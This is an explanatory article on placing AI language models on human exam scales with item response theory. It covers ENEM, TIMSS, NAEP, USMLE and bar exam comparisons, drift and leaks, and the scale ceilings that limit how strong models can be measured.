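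INEP scaled ENEM so that students who graduated from public schools in 2009 had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. According to Jaloto and Primi, candidates in 2019 averaged 521 in languages with a standard deviation of 63, and 523 in mathematics with a standard deviation of 109. A score of 620 was therefore 1.6 standard deviations above the average candidate in languages but only 0.9 above in mathematics. Neither score is comparable to a 620 in TIMSS, because the two tests' scales are unrelated even though they use the same numbers.

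### When an item's difficulty drifts

An item can become easier or harder for people of the same ability, which psychometricians call parameter drift. Items on a topic get easier relative to the others if schools start to teach it earlier, and harder if schools drop it.

Drift in an anchor item distorts the link. Suppose the testing body in the example had used a fifth anchor, which came out 1.3 logits easier because many candidates had seen it. The average change would then be 0.5 logits instead of 0.3, and linking on that average would overstate the ability of the whole second cohort by 0.2 logits. An analyst who notices the outlier can drop it from the anchor set, which returns the average to 0.3. With 103 anchors, the same item would shift the link by only 0.01 logits.

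The TIMSS organisers look for drift before and during calibration. Beforehand, they spend several months reviewing each country's item statistics for patterns that are unusual compared with earlier rounds or other countries, according to the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *Reviewing the Achievement Data* (2025). During calibration, they compare observed success with the fitted curve, as in other checks of model fit, but separately for 2019 and 2023.

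Such checks can find an anchor that behaves differently from the rest, but not a change that affects all the anchors equally. If every anchor had leaked to the same extent, the second cohort would look more able than it was. The analyst would need outside evidence, such as results on another test, to discover the mistake.

Days before ENEM's mathematics and science papers in November 2025, a medical student showed questions on YouTube that were almost identical to ones in the exam (O Popular, 2025). INEP annulled three questions from the exam, which more than 4 million people took (Itabira Online, 2025). Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that the student had paid people to sit INEP's pretests and memorise questions. He denied there was a leak and said he had anticipated parts of the exam by analysing earlier editions and pretests.

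Pretests are a weak point for ENEM because INEP relies on them for calibration. A Gazeta do Acre (2024) describes national pretests that provided a, b and c for thousands of items and linked editions of the exam. People who memorise pretest items can pass them on before INEP uses them. Candidates who have seen an item gain a large advantage, even if the leak causes only a small error in its measured difficulty. For example, if 5% of candidates know the answer to an item that 30% would otherwise get right, the proportion of correct answers rises to 33.5%, which makes the item look about 0.16 logits easier.

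### What an ordinary AI benchmark lacks

AI developers often compare a model's benchmark score with a human baseline. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Fang and Oberski, 2024) criticises how researchers obtain these baselines. Some benchmark creators took the test themselves. The baseline for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, comes from crowd workers, and the one for MATH, a set of competition problems, comes from six university students.

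Six people are too few for a precise average. If their scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% range for the average runs from about 49% to 91%. This range assumes that the researchers drew the six at random from some population. If the six were volunteers or colleagues, the researchers can't know which population the average represents.

Nguyen and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a benchmark of 8,500 school mathematics problems. Its creators say a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one, but they did not test this on a representative sample of students. The intended school grade is also unclear.

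TIMSS tests defined groups of students. According to NCES, the younger group is all students in their fourth year of schooling, provided their average age is at least 9.5. For the eighth-grade test in 2011, the organisers typically drew a random sample of about 150 schools and 4,000 students in each of 56 countries and regions. They chose these sample sizes to keep the standard error of each country's average at or below 0.035 standard deviations, which is about 3.5 points on the reporting scale. An evaluator can therefore compare a model with eighth-graders in a particular country and say how uncertain that country's average is.

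The international TIMSS difficulty values describe an average over countries, because the 2023 calibration counted every country equally, whatever its size. An item may be much easier or harder in any one country.

A bank also comes with evidence about the quality of each item. Benchmark developers may check whether annotators agree on the answers, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, developers do not usually check the items' difficulty and discrimination. Checking these can reveal a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question that the annotators missed.

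Linked items also let evaluators build comparable forms of a test. An evaluator can give a model 40 items this year and 40 different ones next year, and report both results on the same scale. With an ordinary benchmark, if a model scores 80% on one version and the model's successor scores 70% on the next, the successor may be weaker or the questions may be harder.

Finally, the parameters show how precise a score is, which varies along the scale. Jaloto and Primi report average reliabilities of 0.84 for the 2019 ENEM languages test and 0.53 for mathematics. Their formula gives the standard error as the square root of 1 minus the reliability, which is about 0.40 standard deviations for languages and 0.69 for mathematics. The mathematics items were too hard for most candidates.

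Item difficulties in the ENEM mathematics bank cluster about two standard deviations above average ability, so the bank measures strong candidates better than weak ones. Jaloto and Primi simulated an adaptive test that stopped once the standard error fell to 0.30 or the candidate had answered 45 items. Twenty items were enough for scores between about 615 and 798, while every simulated candidate below 445 answered the maximum of 45.

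### The banks open to AI researchers

Nguyen and colleagues set three conditions for using an existing test: a clear human reference population, public items, and access to either people's answers or the item parameters. NAEP and ENEM meet these conditions, as do certain years of TIMSS and PIRLS, a related survey of reading at age nine or ten. Nguyen and colleagues were too pessimistic in believing that only the TIMSS and PIRLS years were ready to use.

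Other banks partly meet these requirements. NBME released 667 retired USMLE items for a 2024 competition in predicting difficulty, described in *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty* (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024). In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined these items with SAT questions and English reading tests from Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *The Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023).

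| Bank | Items | People behind the labels | Label | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMSS and PIRLS | 88 in TIMSS 2011 eighth-grade mathematics; further sets from some years | About 4,000 students in each of 56 countries and regions (TIMSS 2011), each answering part of the test | IRT parameters and individual answers | Public; copyright rules out commercial use |
| NAEP | More than 3,000 across all subjects | National samples in grades 4, 8 and 12; size varies | IRT parameters and share choosing each option | Public online tool |
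| ENEM | 1,031 from 2017–2022 | National pretests; answers from millions of exam candidates are also available | IRT parameters and individual answers | Public; in Portuguese |
| USMLE | 667 | More than about 300 medical students per item | Transformed share of correct answers | On request; non-commercial |
| Cambridge reading set | 793 questions on 120 texts | Learners of English; number not stated by the owner | Rescaled b; facility and discrimination of answer options for 78 texts | Registration; non-commercial |
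| SAT | Thousands; Li and colleagues used 2,723 | SAT candidates; number not stated by the owner | Easy, medium or hard | Public; no account needed |

Often only some of the questions in a bank are usable. NAEP has released more than 3,000 questions, according to its website, but Säuberli and colleagues used only 549 because they wanted four-option questions in reading, history and economics that a model could answer from text alone. Of the ENEM questions that Brant and colleagues collected, 38% include a figure, table or photograph, and the share rises to 62.5% in mathematics.

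Converting items with images to text changes the question. Brant and colleagues had language models transcribe the images, then translated all the items into English. They left in minor transcription errors to reflect realistic use. The official difficulty, however, reflects how Brazilians performed on the original Portuguese items with their pictures. The USMLE set lacks the images, but NBME marks the items that had one, so researchers can exclude them.

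A bank's released items may also differ from the rest. NAEP warned on its website in 2004 that the released questions did not cover the full content or range of difficulty of each assessment, because the organisers kept most questions for future use. Each released item's parameters still place it correctly on the scale, but the percentage correct on the released items may differ from the percentage on the whole test.

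### What the labels leave out

The SAT labels contain the least information. College Board's *SAT Suite Question Bank FAQs/Help Topics* (2020) says that the levels reflect student performance, and that students answered easy questions correctly more often than hard ones. It gives no cut-off points, so a "medium" question could be much harder than another "medium" question and almost as hard as a "hard" one.

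Using only three levels loses little when measuring how well a model ranks the questions overall. If the levels were equally common, a model that put all the questions in the right order would still have a rank correlation of about 0.94 with the labels. But three levels cannot show whether a model correctly orders the questions within a level, and they cannot serve as a scale for estimating ability.

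The Cambridge set has finer labels, with b values on a scale from 0 to 100. Säuberli and colleagues found no precise account of how Cambridge had rescaled them. Without one, nobody can convert a value of 60 back into an ability or calculate the chance that an average learner would answer correctly. They therefore left the set out of their IRT analysis and used only the response distributions, which are available for 504 items. Li and colleagues used the rescaled values only to rank items, which is safe as long as the rescaling kept the order.

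The response distributions cover texts from B1, an intermediate level of English, to C2, the highest level in the European framework. If learners take the test for their own level, facilities from different levels are no more comparable than those from different NAEP grades. Researchers should compare facilities within a level, as Säuberli and colleagues did.

For USMLE, NBME linearly transformed the proportion of examinees who answered each item correctly so that harder items have higher values. Li and colleagues report a range from 0 to 1.3, so the label cannot simply be the share of wrong answers, which never exceeds 1. An item labelled 0.7 is harder than one labelled 0.4, but without the formula a researcher cannot say by how many percentage points. The transformation does not change the strength of correlations, so it does little harm to studies that report only those.

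Group dependence matters more for these labels because the 667 items come from all three Steps of USMLE, which doctors in training take at different stages. NBME records each item's Step, so researchers can analyse the Steps separately. Sampling error also limits the ranking. With 300 examinees per item, two percentages of correct answers near 60% have to differ by about eight points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

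Kapoor, Truong and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Prediction of Item Difficulty for Reading Comprehension Items* with reading tests for grades 3 to 8 in New York and Texas. The data gave the percentage of correct answers, so they had to recover IRT difficulties from those percentages before treating the items as one bank.

Even with full IRT parameters, ranking items by b can be misleading if some multiple-choice items have a guessing parameter c and others do not. This is the case in TIMSS 2023. The analysts kept the three-parameter model, which includes c, for multiple-choice items from 2019, but because c is so hard to estimate, they used the two-parameter model for new ones unless it fitted badly. A researcher could instead rank the items by the success rate calculated for an average student.

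*IRT Parameters for the National Assessment of Education Progress* is a data package that contains NAEP parameters from 1990 to 2015. It also lists items that analysts dropped or rescored for not fitting the model. A researcher who uses the parameters without checking this list may treat an item differently than NAEP did.

All these labels can also become outdated. The TIMSS organisers re-estimate an item's parameters until they retire it. A difficulty estimate from 2011 describes the students of 2011, and teaching may have changed since.

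### Secrecy and publication

A testing body can reuse an item only while future candidates have not seen it. Secrecy therefore protects the fairness of the exam and the anchor items that keep different versions of it on the same scale. It also saves money, because every published item needs a replacement that must be pretested on enough people. Yaneva and colleagues point out that the need for examinees limits how many new items a testing body can pretest, which can lead it to overuse existing ones.

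INEP lets the public see ENEM booklets right after the exam, but it collects the booklets of ENCCEJA, an exam for people who did not finish school at the usual age, because it may reuse the questions. *Decisão CMRI 167* (Comissão Mista de Reavaliação de Informações, 2025) records this explanation, which INEP gave to Brazil's federal commission for freedom-of-information appeals. Even for ENEM, INEP has refused to publish its reasons for each wrong answer option because, it says, the material is still in its bank (Comissão Mista de Reavaliação de Informações, *Decisão CMRI nº 173/2025/CMRI/CC/PR*, 2025).

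The ENEM parameters became public gradually. According to a decision by the Comissão Mista de Reavaliação de Informações (2022), INEP at first argued that it could release them only five years after an exam. In another case before the same commission (2022), INEP handed over the parameters for 2009 to 2016 and said that those for 2020 had been online since February of that year.

Publishing a question bank lets other researchers repeat an evaluation, find errors in the answer key and test new models on the same items. It also makes the items likely to end up in training data. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem, which changes what its score measures.

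Nguyen and colleagues gave four reasons to think that the TIMSS 2011 items had not leaked into training data. The items were under copyright, they were hard to extract from a PDF, they did not appear in existing mathematics benchmarks as far as the researchers knew, and two models did not recognise the items' identification numbers. The last reason is weak, because a model can learn a question without learning its number. The second and third reasons stopped applying to later models when the researchers published the items in a machine-readable format as a new benchmark.

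Some owners try to let researchers use their questions without making them public. Cambridge forbids users to pass its reading set on, even to others who have signed the licence. Users may run the questions only on models they host themselves or through commercial services that do not keep the data for training. NBME also forbids redistribution, and the terms in its *BEA 2024 Shared Task Data* let it review a paper before publication and require changes to protect privacy, confidential information or its intellectual property. Such rules reduce the risk of leaks, but they depend on every user obeying them and make it harder for outsiders to check a result.

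ENEM offers another way to limit exposure because each year's exam contains new questions. A model whose training ended before the exam cannot have learned them from the published booklet. INEP links each exam to earlier ones, which puts the difficulties of the new questions on the same scale. However, an evaluator may have to wait for the official parameters, and pretest questions can circulate before the exam, as happened in 2025.

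A testing body could also run AI systems on its secret items and publish only the scores and margins of error. Nguyen and colleagues recommend working with testing bodies to overcome the shortage of public items. The secret items would stay private as long as the model's developer did not keep them, but other researchers would have to trust the testing body's scoring.

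## How is an AI system scored on a scale built from human answers?

To place an AI system on a human scale, the evaluator gives it a bank's items, marks its answers with the official key or rubric, and estimates θ with the item parameters fixed at the values estimated from human answers. If the evaluator included AI systems' answers and re-estimated the parameters, the item curves would shift towards those systems' results, and θ = 0 might no longer represent the average of the reference population.

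### Finding the ability that fits the answers

Suppose a test has two items, both with b = 0 and no guessing, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other of 0.5. An AI system gets the a = 2 item right and the a = 0.5 item wrong. The evaluator calculates how probable this result is at each ability:

| Ability θ | Chance of getting the a = 2 item right | Chance of getting the a = 0.5 item wrong | Chance of both |
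|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 62% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.86 | 85% | 39% | 33% |
| 2 | 98% | 27% | 26% |

The last column peaks at θ ≈ 0.86, which is the maximum likelihood estimate. A system that got the a = 2 item wrong and the other right would get −0.86. Both systems score 50%, but their estimates are 1.7 standard deviations apart because success on a steep item is much stronger evidence of ability.

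The main alternative is a Bayesian average, also called the expected a posteriori estimate. It multiplies a prior distribution of ability by the likelihood at each value of θ and takes the mean of the resulting distribution. With a standard normal prior, the two estimates in the example shrink to about +0.43 and −0.43, because two answers are only weak evidence that a respondent differs from the average. INEP scores ENEM candidates this way (Taschetto and Fileto, 2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*). The prior makes sense for candidates because they come from roughly the population it describes. An AI system does not come from that population, so in its case the prior is only a convention, and it pulls extreme estimates towards the human average.

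The evaluator must use the same formula as the testing body. A system that answers 75% of items correctly, where the items have a = 1, b = 0 and no guessing, has θ = 0.65 if the formula includes the factor 1.7, but 1.10 if the evaluator leaves it out. Items with partial credit need an extended formula that gives a probability for each possible mark.

### Marking, prompts, repeated runs and images

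Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but open answers need to be marked with the same rubric as the human answers. If the evaluator's markers are more lenient than the original markers, the system's ability will be overestimated because the parameters are fixed. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, raises this problem for GPT-4's essays on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers in many US states. The researchers who graded the essays were lawyers, but they reported no formal rubric and no training as bar exam graders. They compared the essays with Maryland's "representative good answers", whose marks are unknown. Official graders, by contrast, first mark a shared set of 30 essays to make sure they apply the same standard.

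The wording of the prompt can affect the score as much as the marking does. Martínez gave GPT-4 the exam's multiple-choice questions twice, first with only a request to answer them and then with detailed instructions and several worked examples. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5%, which would move GPT-4 from about the 70th to the 95th percentile of people who sat the exam in July. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, had no significant effect. Some instructions also change what the test measures. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) compares 11 language models with real students on NAEP questions and also asks the models to answer as an average student in a given grade. A model may score low under that instruction because it imitates the student well rather than because it lacks ability.

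Evaluators often run a test several times to average out such effects. Nguyen and colleagues used 11 versions of the system prompt on TIMSS, estimated θ for each, and combined the estimates with weights based on their precision. This method treats the estimates as independent, so if each had a standard error of 0.30, the combined standard error would be 0.09. But if a system gets the same 60 items right and the same 28 wrong in every run, the later runs add no information about how it would do on other items. Takayama and Shimizu similarly note that, in calibration, repeated queries to one fixed model may reduce noise but do not create more independent respondents. It is safer to average each item's score across runs, so that an item answered correctly in 6 of 11 runs counts as 0.55, and to base the standard error on the number of items.

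For models that expose their internal probabilities, Takayama and Shimizu use the probability assigned to the correct option, rescaled so that the options' probabilities add up to 1. This also gives a value between 0 and 1 for each item, but takes only one query.

Evaluators must decide how to handle items with images. Over a third of the TIMSS items that Nguyen and colleagues used have visual elements, so they chose models that accept images. Taschetto and Fileto used a set of ENEM questions with official text descriptions of the pictures. An evaluator can also drop these items, since the remaining ones keep their parameters, but the score becomes less precise and covers less of the subject. Dropping the 62.5% of ENEM mathematics questions that contain a visual element would shrink a 45-item test to about 17 items. For items with a = 1 and no guessing, the smallest possible standard error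 would rise from 0.30 to 0.49.

Giving a system the question without its image is worse. In *PISA-Bench*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) removed the images from PISA questions to check whether models had memorised the answers. The average accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 60% to 35%. If the questions were Rasch items of equal difficulty, removing the images alone would lower the model's estimated ability by about one logit.

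### How much each answer counts

Under the Rasch model, when all respondents take the same items, everyone with 30 correct answers gets the same θ, whichever 30 they were. This is because the maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. Getting a hard item right counts strongly in a respondent's favor, but missing an easy item counts against them just as strongly, and the two effects cancel. This contradicts the common belief that IRT gives more credit for hard items. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, write in their introduction that getting two hard items right implies higher proficiency than getting one easy and one hard item right.

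Item difficulty affects ability estimates when respondents take different tests. Thirty correct answers out of 45 give an ability estimate of θ = 1.69 if all the items have difficulty b = 1, but −0.31 if they all have b = −1.

In the two-parameter model, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination a. Difficulty still does not affect the weight, although hard items will count more in a bank where they discriminate better than easy ones.

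With guessing, the weight of a correct answer depends on difficulty too, and it favours easy items:

weight = a(P − c) / ((1 − c)P)

This formula has a simple interpretation. Suppose a respondent either knows the answer or guesses with a chance c of being right. The fraction (P − c)/(1 − c) is then the chance that they know it. Dividing by P gives the share of correct answers that come from knowledge, so the weight is a times that share. For items with a = 1 and c = 0.25, the weights are:

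| Difficulty b | Weight at θ = 0 | Weight at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

When an average respondent gets the b = 3 item right, it is probably a lucky guess, so it earns little credit. The same respondent loses almost a full point for missing the easy b = −2 item.

For example, a test might have three such items, with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. One respondent misses only the hardest item, and another misses only the easiest. Both have two correct answers, but with a standard normal prior their Bayesian averages are +0.18 and −0.33. Maximum likelihood gives 0.86 for the first respondent and no finite value for the second, because guessing explains the second respondent's answers better the lower the assumed ability is.

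These differences are usually modest on a long test. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) reports that most of the variation in ENEM candidates' official scores comes from the share of correct answers. The weights in the table also become more equal as ability rises, so for a very strong AI system, even scoring with the three-parameter model is close to counting correct answers weighted by a.

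### Early results on crowd workers and school students

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, were among the first to score an AI system on a scale calibrated on people. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They took 180 sentence pairs from an existing benchmark. All five original annotators had agreed on the label for half of the pairs, and four of the five had agreed for the other half. About 1,000 US-based workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site labelled each half. They then dropped pairs that did not fit the statistical model or barely separated stronger from weaker respondents, which left 124, and built separate scales for the different labels.

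They then scored an LSTM, a type of neural network that was common at the time:

| Sentence pairs | Ability θ | Percentile among workers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, unanimous | −0.13 | 45 | 96.5% |
| Contradiction, unanimous | 1.54 | 94 | 87.9% |
| Contradiction, four of five | 1.78 | 96 | 78.9% |
| Neutral, unanimous | 0.42 | 66 | 88.0% |
| Neutral, four of five | 0.44 | 67 | 83.0% |

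The network had its highest accuracy but its lowest ability estimate on the entailment pairs, because people found them very easy too. On contradictions, it was less accurate on the harder set, but its θ was similar on both sets, as it should be if θ measures ability separately from test difficulty. Comparing accuracy with θ is only approximate here, since the accuracies come from a larger set of pairs than the ability estimates. The entailment estimate is also imprecise because all the entailment pairs had difficulties between about −3.3 and −1.9, so they could separate weak workers from each other but not average workers from good ones.

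In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues used a much better-defined reference population, eighth-graders from 56 countries and regions. They gave GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini-Pro-Vision 88 mathematics items from TIMSS 2011: 48 multiple-choice questions, 30 open questions marked right or wrong, and 10 with partial credit. They marked the answers by hand with the official rubrics and used maximum likelihood to place both models among the students.

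GPT-4 with Vision had a higher estimated score than the average student in every country, both with IRT and with the percentage of correct answers. With percentages, its 95% confidence interval did not overlap South Korea's, the next best, but with IRT it did. Gemini-Pro-Vision moved from eighth place with percentages to seventh with IRT. Some countries moved further, such as Hungary, which fell from 11th to 16th.

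The overlap with South Korea matters more than the changes in rank because it removes the evidence that GPT-4 was ahead. The overlap may be understated, since the method of combining the 11 runs probably made the models' intervals too narrow. Many students in each country also score well above the national average, so beating it does not mean beating the best students.

### ENEM and a medical item bank

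Taschetto and Fileto scored ten models on the 2022 and 2023 ENEM exams with INEP's official parameters. Their main example is a pair of models with about 75% correct overall:

| Subject | DeepSeek R1: correct | DeepSeek R1: θ | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 68% | 1.71 | 30% | −0.30 |
| Natural sciences | 67% | 1.72 | 80% | 1.74 |
| Human sciences | 82% | 1.15 | 96% | 1.94 |
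| Languages | 84% | 1.17 | 93% | 1.75 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 differ by two standard deviations in mathematics. An overall percentage can hide a weakness this large, but finding it doesn't require IRT, since the mathematics percentages already differ by 39 points. The natural sciences results better illustrate what IRT adds. GPT-4o got 13 percentage points more of those questions right, yet the two models' IRT estimates are almost equal. This can happen if the questions that DeepSeek R1 missed carried little weight.

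Some of the published figures look wrong, so these results need caution. Llama 4 Scout has a mathematics estimate of +0.92 with 27% correct, while Llama 4 Maverick has −0.52 with 32%. Scout's estimate may be missing a minus sign. The percentages for o3, o1 and o4-mini fit a 45-question mathematics test, but INEP annulled one question each year, leaving 44. The text puts o1 ahead of o3-mini in natural sciences, but the table shows the reverse. The row that the text calls GPT-4o is labeled "GPT-4 1", so it may belong to a different model. Taschetto and Fileto cite an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4o got roughly 88% on the same two exams.

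They also report a single θ for the whole exam. This number has no official counterpart and mixes four scales, because INEP calibrates and scores each subject separately.

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study with far more items. It tested 38 models on a secret Chinese bank of 2,815 multiple-choice medical questions, which avoids the risk that the models had seen them. More than 40,000 medical students in their fourth or fifth year had provided the answers used to calibrate the questions. The researchers estimated each model's ability, θ, using the two-parameter model and a Bayesian average. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with θ = 2.25, which is above about 99% of the students if their abilities are normally distributed. GPT-4o scored 1.75, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored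 −0.79.

The items in this bank are unusually similar, with standard deviations of only 0.20 for difficulty and 0.08 for discrimination. As a result, θ is almost a direct conversion of the percentage correct. For an item with average parameters, GPT-4o's 85.5% converts to a θ of 1.74, close to the published 1.75. Ranking the 38 models by θ gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The calibration is useful here because it allows shorter tests and a comparison with medical students.

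That comparison is less reliable at the bottom of the scale, because the two-parameter model has no parameter for guessing. If all the questions have five options, like the example Zheng and colleagues print, random answers would be right 20% of the time and give θ ≈ −1.4, placing a system with no medical knowledge above about 8% of the students. At the top, o1 leads Gemini Pro by only 0.01, while the standard error is about 0.06 even with all 2,815 items, so the study does not establish which is better.

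### The same score in different company

People often turn a score into a percentile, which depends on the comparison group as well as on the score. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Martínez took the reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with four groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
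|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat a February exam | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Everyone who sat a July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July rows come from score tables for Illinois, whose exam was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam. Most people who take the exam in February have failed it before, and repeat candidates score much lower on average than first-timers. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeaters and 284 were first-timers. Martínez estimated the other two rows by assuming that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution.

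The last row is calculated from the one above it. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, so about 69% pass. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers, including the 31% who failed, so it beat 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48% for this group, which doesn't match the paper's tables.

The researchers who first graded GPT-4's exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The 90th percentile was a fair reading of a February table but a poor basis for a claim about bar candidates in general, for which the July figure is better. A comparison with practising lawyers would need the last row or, ideally, data on lawyers with some years of experience, who might do worse on an exam they have not recently studied for.

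An ability estimate has the same limitation. The medical students in the Chinese calibration had not yet finished their degrees, so o1's estimate of 2.25 measures it against those students, not against doctors.

### Why the scale runs out at the top

A test measures best where its items are neither too easy nor too hard for the respondent. Psychometricians express this as test information. Without guessing, each item contributes

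a²P(1 − P)

and the standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain.

For a test of 45 items, all with a = 1 and b = 1, the results are:

| Ability θ | Expected correct answers, no guessing | Chance of a perfect score, no guessing | Standard error, no guessing | Standard error, c = 0.25 |
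|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | practically zero | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 39.6 | 0.3% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 44.2 | 44% | 1.12 | 1.30 |

At θ = 1, each of the 45 items adds 0.25 to the information, for a total of 11.25 and a standard error of 0.30. At θ = 5, each item adds only 0.018, and the standard error is almost four times as large. The margin of error is then more than two units in either direction, so the test can hardly distinguish a system at 4 from one at 6.

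A perfect score has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. Its probability is P(θ) multiplied by itself 45 times, which rises steadily as θ increases, so a higher ability always fits better. Evaluators who want a number have to add an assumption, and the number then depends on it:

| Estimation method | 44 of 45 correct | 45 of 45 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4.8 | no finite value |
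| Weighted likelihood | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Bayesian average, prior with standard deviation 1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Bayesian average, prior with standard deviation 2 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Weighted likelihood corrects for bias and keeps the estimates for extreme scores finite. On this test, it has the same effect as adding half a correct answer and half a wrong one. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses it to place simulated people on rating scales for digital skills, again with fixed parameters from human data. According to the paper, the highest and lowest values represent extreme response patterns and do not distinguish between levels beyond the ends of the scale.

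Other published scores need the same warning. Haller and colleagues estimated PISA scores from the image questions whose official difficulties they could find. They limited θ to between −3 and 3, which corresponds to about 200 and 800 points. GPT-4o's reading score is 800 in all six languages, which means it answered every available question correctly and the cap set its score. The test was also very short. The Rasch model gives one score for each number of correct answers, and only 13 different reading scores occur across the five translated versions, which suggests about 14 questions. In those versions, a single mistake lowers the score from 800 to 713.

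Haller and colleagues also reworded questions and added answer options where needed, so the official difficulties may no longer apply. They describe the scores as rough indications. They write that the models did worse than students in mathematics, but in their table GPT-4o averages 559, against 485 for students in the same countries in 2022.

Taschetto and Fileto report that o3 scored 100% in human sciences on the ENEM, with an estimate of 2.69. That is the highest estimate their method can give on that test, so a much better successor would also get 2.69.

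Zheng and colleagues' adaptive test shows that items can give less information about a system even before it reaches a perfect score. After each answer, the program chose the unused item that would give the most information at the current ability estimate, and it stopped once the standard error was about 0.3. It needed 23 items for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is near the middle of the scale. It needed 73 for o1 because o1's ability is well above 1.44, the difficulty of the hardest item in the bank. The average was 37 items, or 1.3% of the bank.

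Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is closer agreement than such a short test should produce, because several models are only 0.01 apart on the full bank, and errors of 0.3 should have swapped at least some of them.

### Scoring the models of 2026

The best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than o1 and o3, so they will score at or near the ceiling on most school and licensing exams. The evaluator can still report a lower limit for θ on such a test. In the 45-item example, a system with θ = 3.7 has a 5% chance of a perfect score, and weaker systems have a smaller chance. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that θ is at least 3.7, but it doesn't show how much higher θ might be.

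Even a lower limit this high relies on extrapolation. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 9,000 is above 3.7, and about one in 3.5 million is above 5. A calibration sample of a few thousand people contains almost nobody at these levels, so the shape of the curve there comes from the formula, not from observed answers.

Faults in the test also matter more near the ceiling. If two of the 45 answer keys are wrong, a system that answers every item correctly scores 43, and its maximum likelihood estimate is 4.1. A slightly weaker system that makes one real mistake has an estimate of 3.6. Differences between the strongest systems may then depend more on faulty keys and odd wordings than on ability. Evaluators should read every item that a near-perfect system misses before they interpret its score.

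Harder items would raise the ceiling. With b = 4 instead of 1, the same 45 items would give a standard error of 0.34 at θ = 5. But testing bodies have little reason to keep such items, because they provide almost no information about human candidates. NBME usually requires that at least 30% of candidates answer an item correctly, which excludes difficulties above about 1 if ability has a standard normal distribution and items have a = 1 and no guessing. ENEM mathematics is more useful for strong systems, since its items cluster around b = 2. With 45 items of that difficulty, a = 1 and no guessing, the standard error at θ = 3 would be 0.34, compared with 0.46 for items with b = 1.

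An evaluator can also choose a test meant for a stronger group. Along with the eighth-grade items, Nguyen and colleagues released TIMSS tests in advanced mathematics and physics for students at the end of secondary school. The same system might get a lower θ on these tests than on the eighth-grade test, because the reference population is more advanced and the scales are not linked.

Scales built from human answers still work well for systems in the range where people's abilities vary. In the medical study, 22 of the 38 models had estimates between −1 and 1, where the question bank is most precise. Small models that run on a phone or a hospital's own computers may well fall in this range, and an adaptive test can place them with about 25 to 30 questions.

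## Are the questions that are hard for people also hard for AI systems?

How hard a question is for people only partly predicts how hard it is for AI systems. In recent studies, the correlation between the two is usually between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the subject, the models and the method. The correlation can be low even when the same questions are hard for both, because strong models make so few mistakes that their results contain little information about which questions are harder.

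*Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (Lalor, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used IRT to estimate, from people's answers, the difficulty of examples in two language tasks. One was the kind of sentence-pair task that Lalor, Wu and Yu used in 2016, and the other was deciding whether a text is positive or negative. An example's difficulty for people affected how likely neural networks were to answer it correctly. As the networks trained on more data, they learned the easy examples faster than the hard ones.

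### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers usually give the items to several AI systems and calculate each item's machine facility, the share of systems that answer it correctly. They then calculate the rank correlation between human and machine facility. It is 1 if the items are in the same order on both measures, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties and both difficulties are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.40 means that people and machines agree on which of two random items is harder about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

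Li and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the AI models' answers and compared the resulting machine difficulties with the human labels. When every AI model answers every item, the Rasch difficulties put the items in the same order as machine facility, so the rank correlation is the same.

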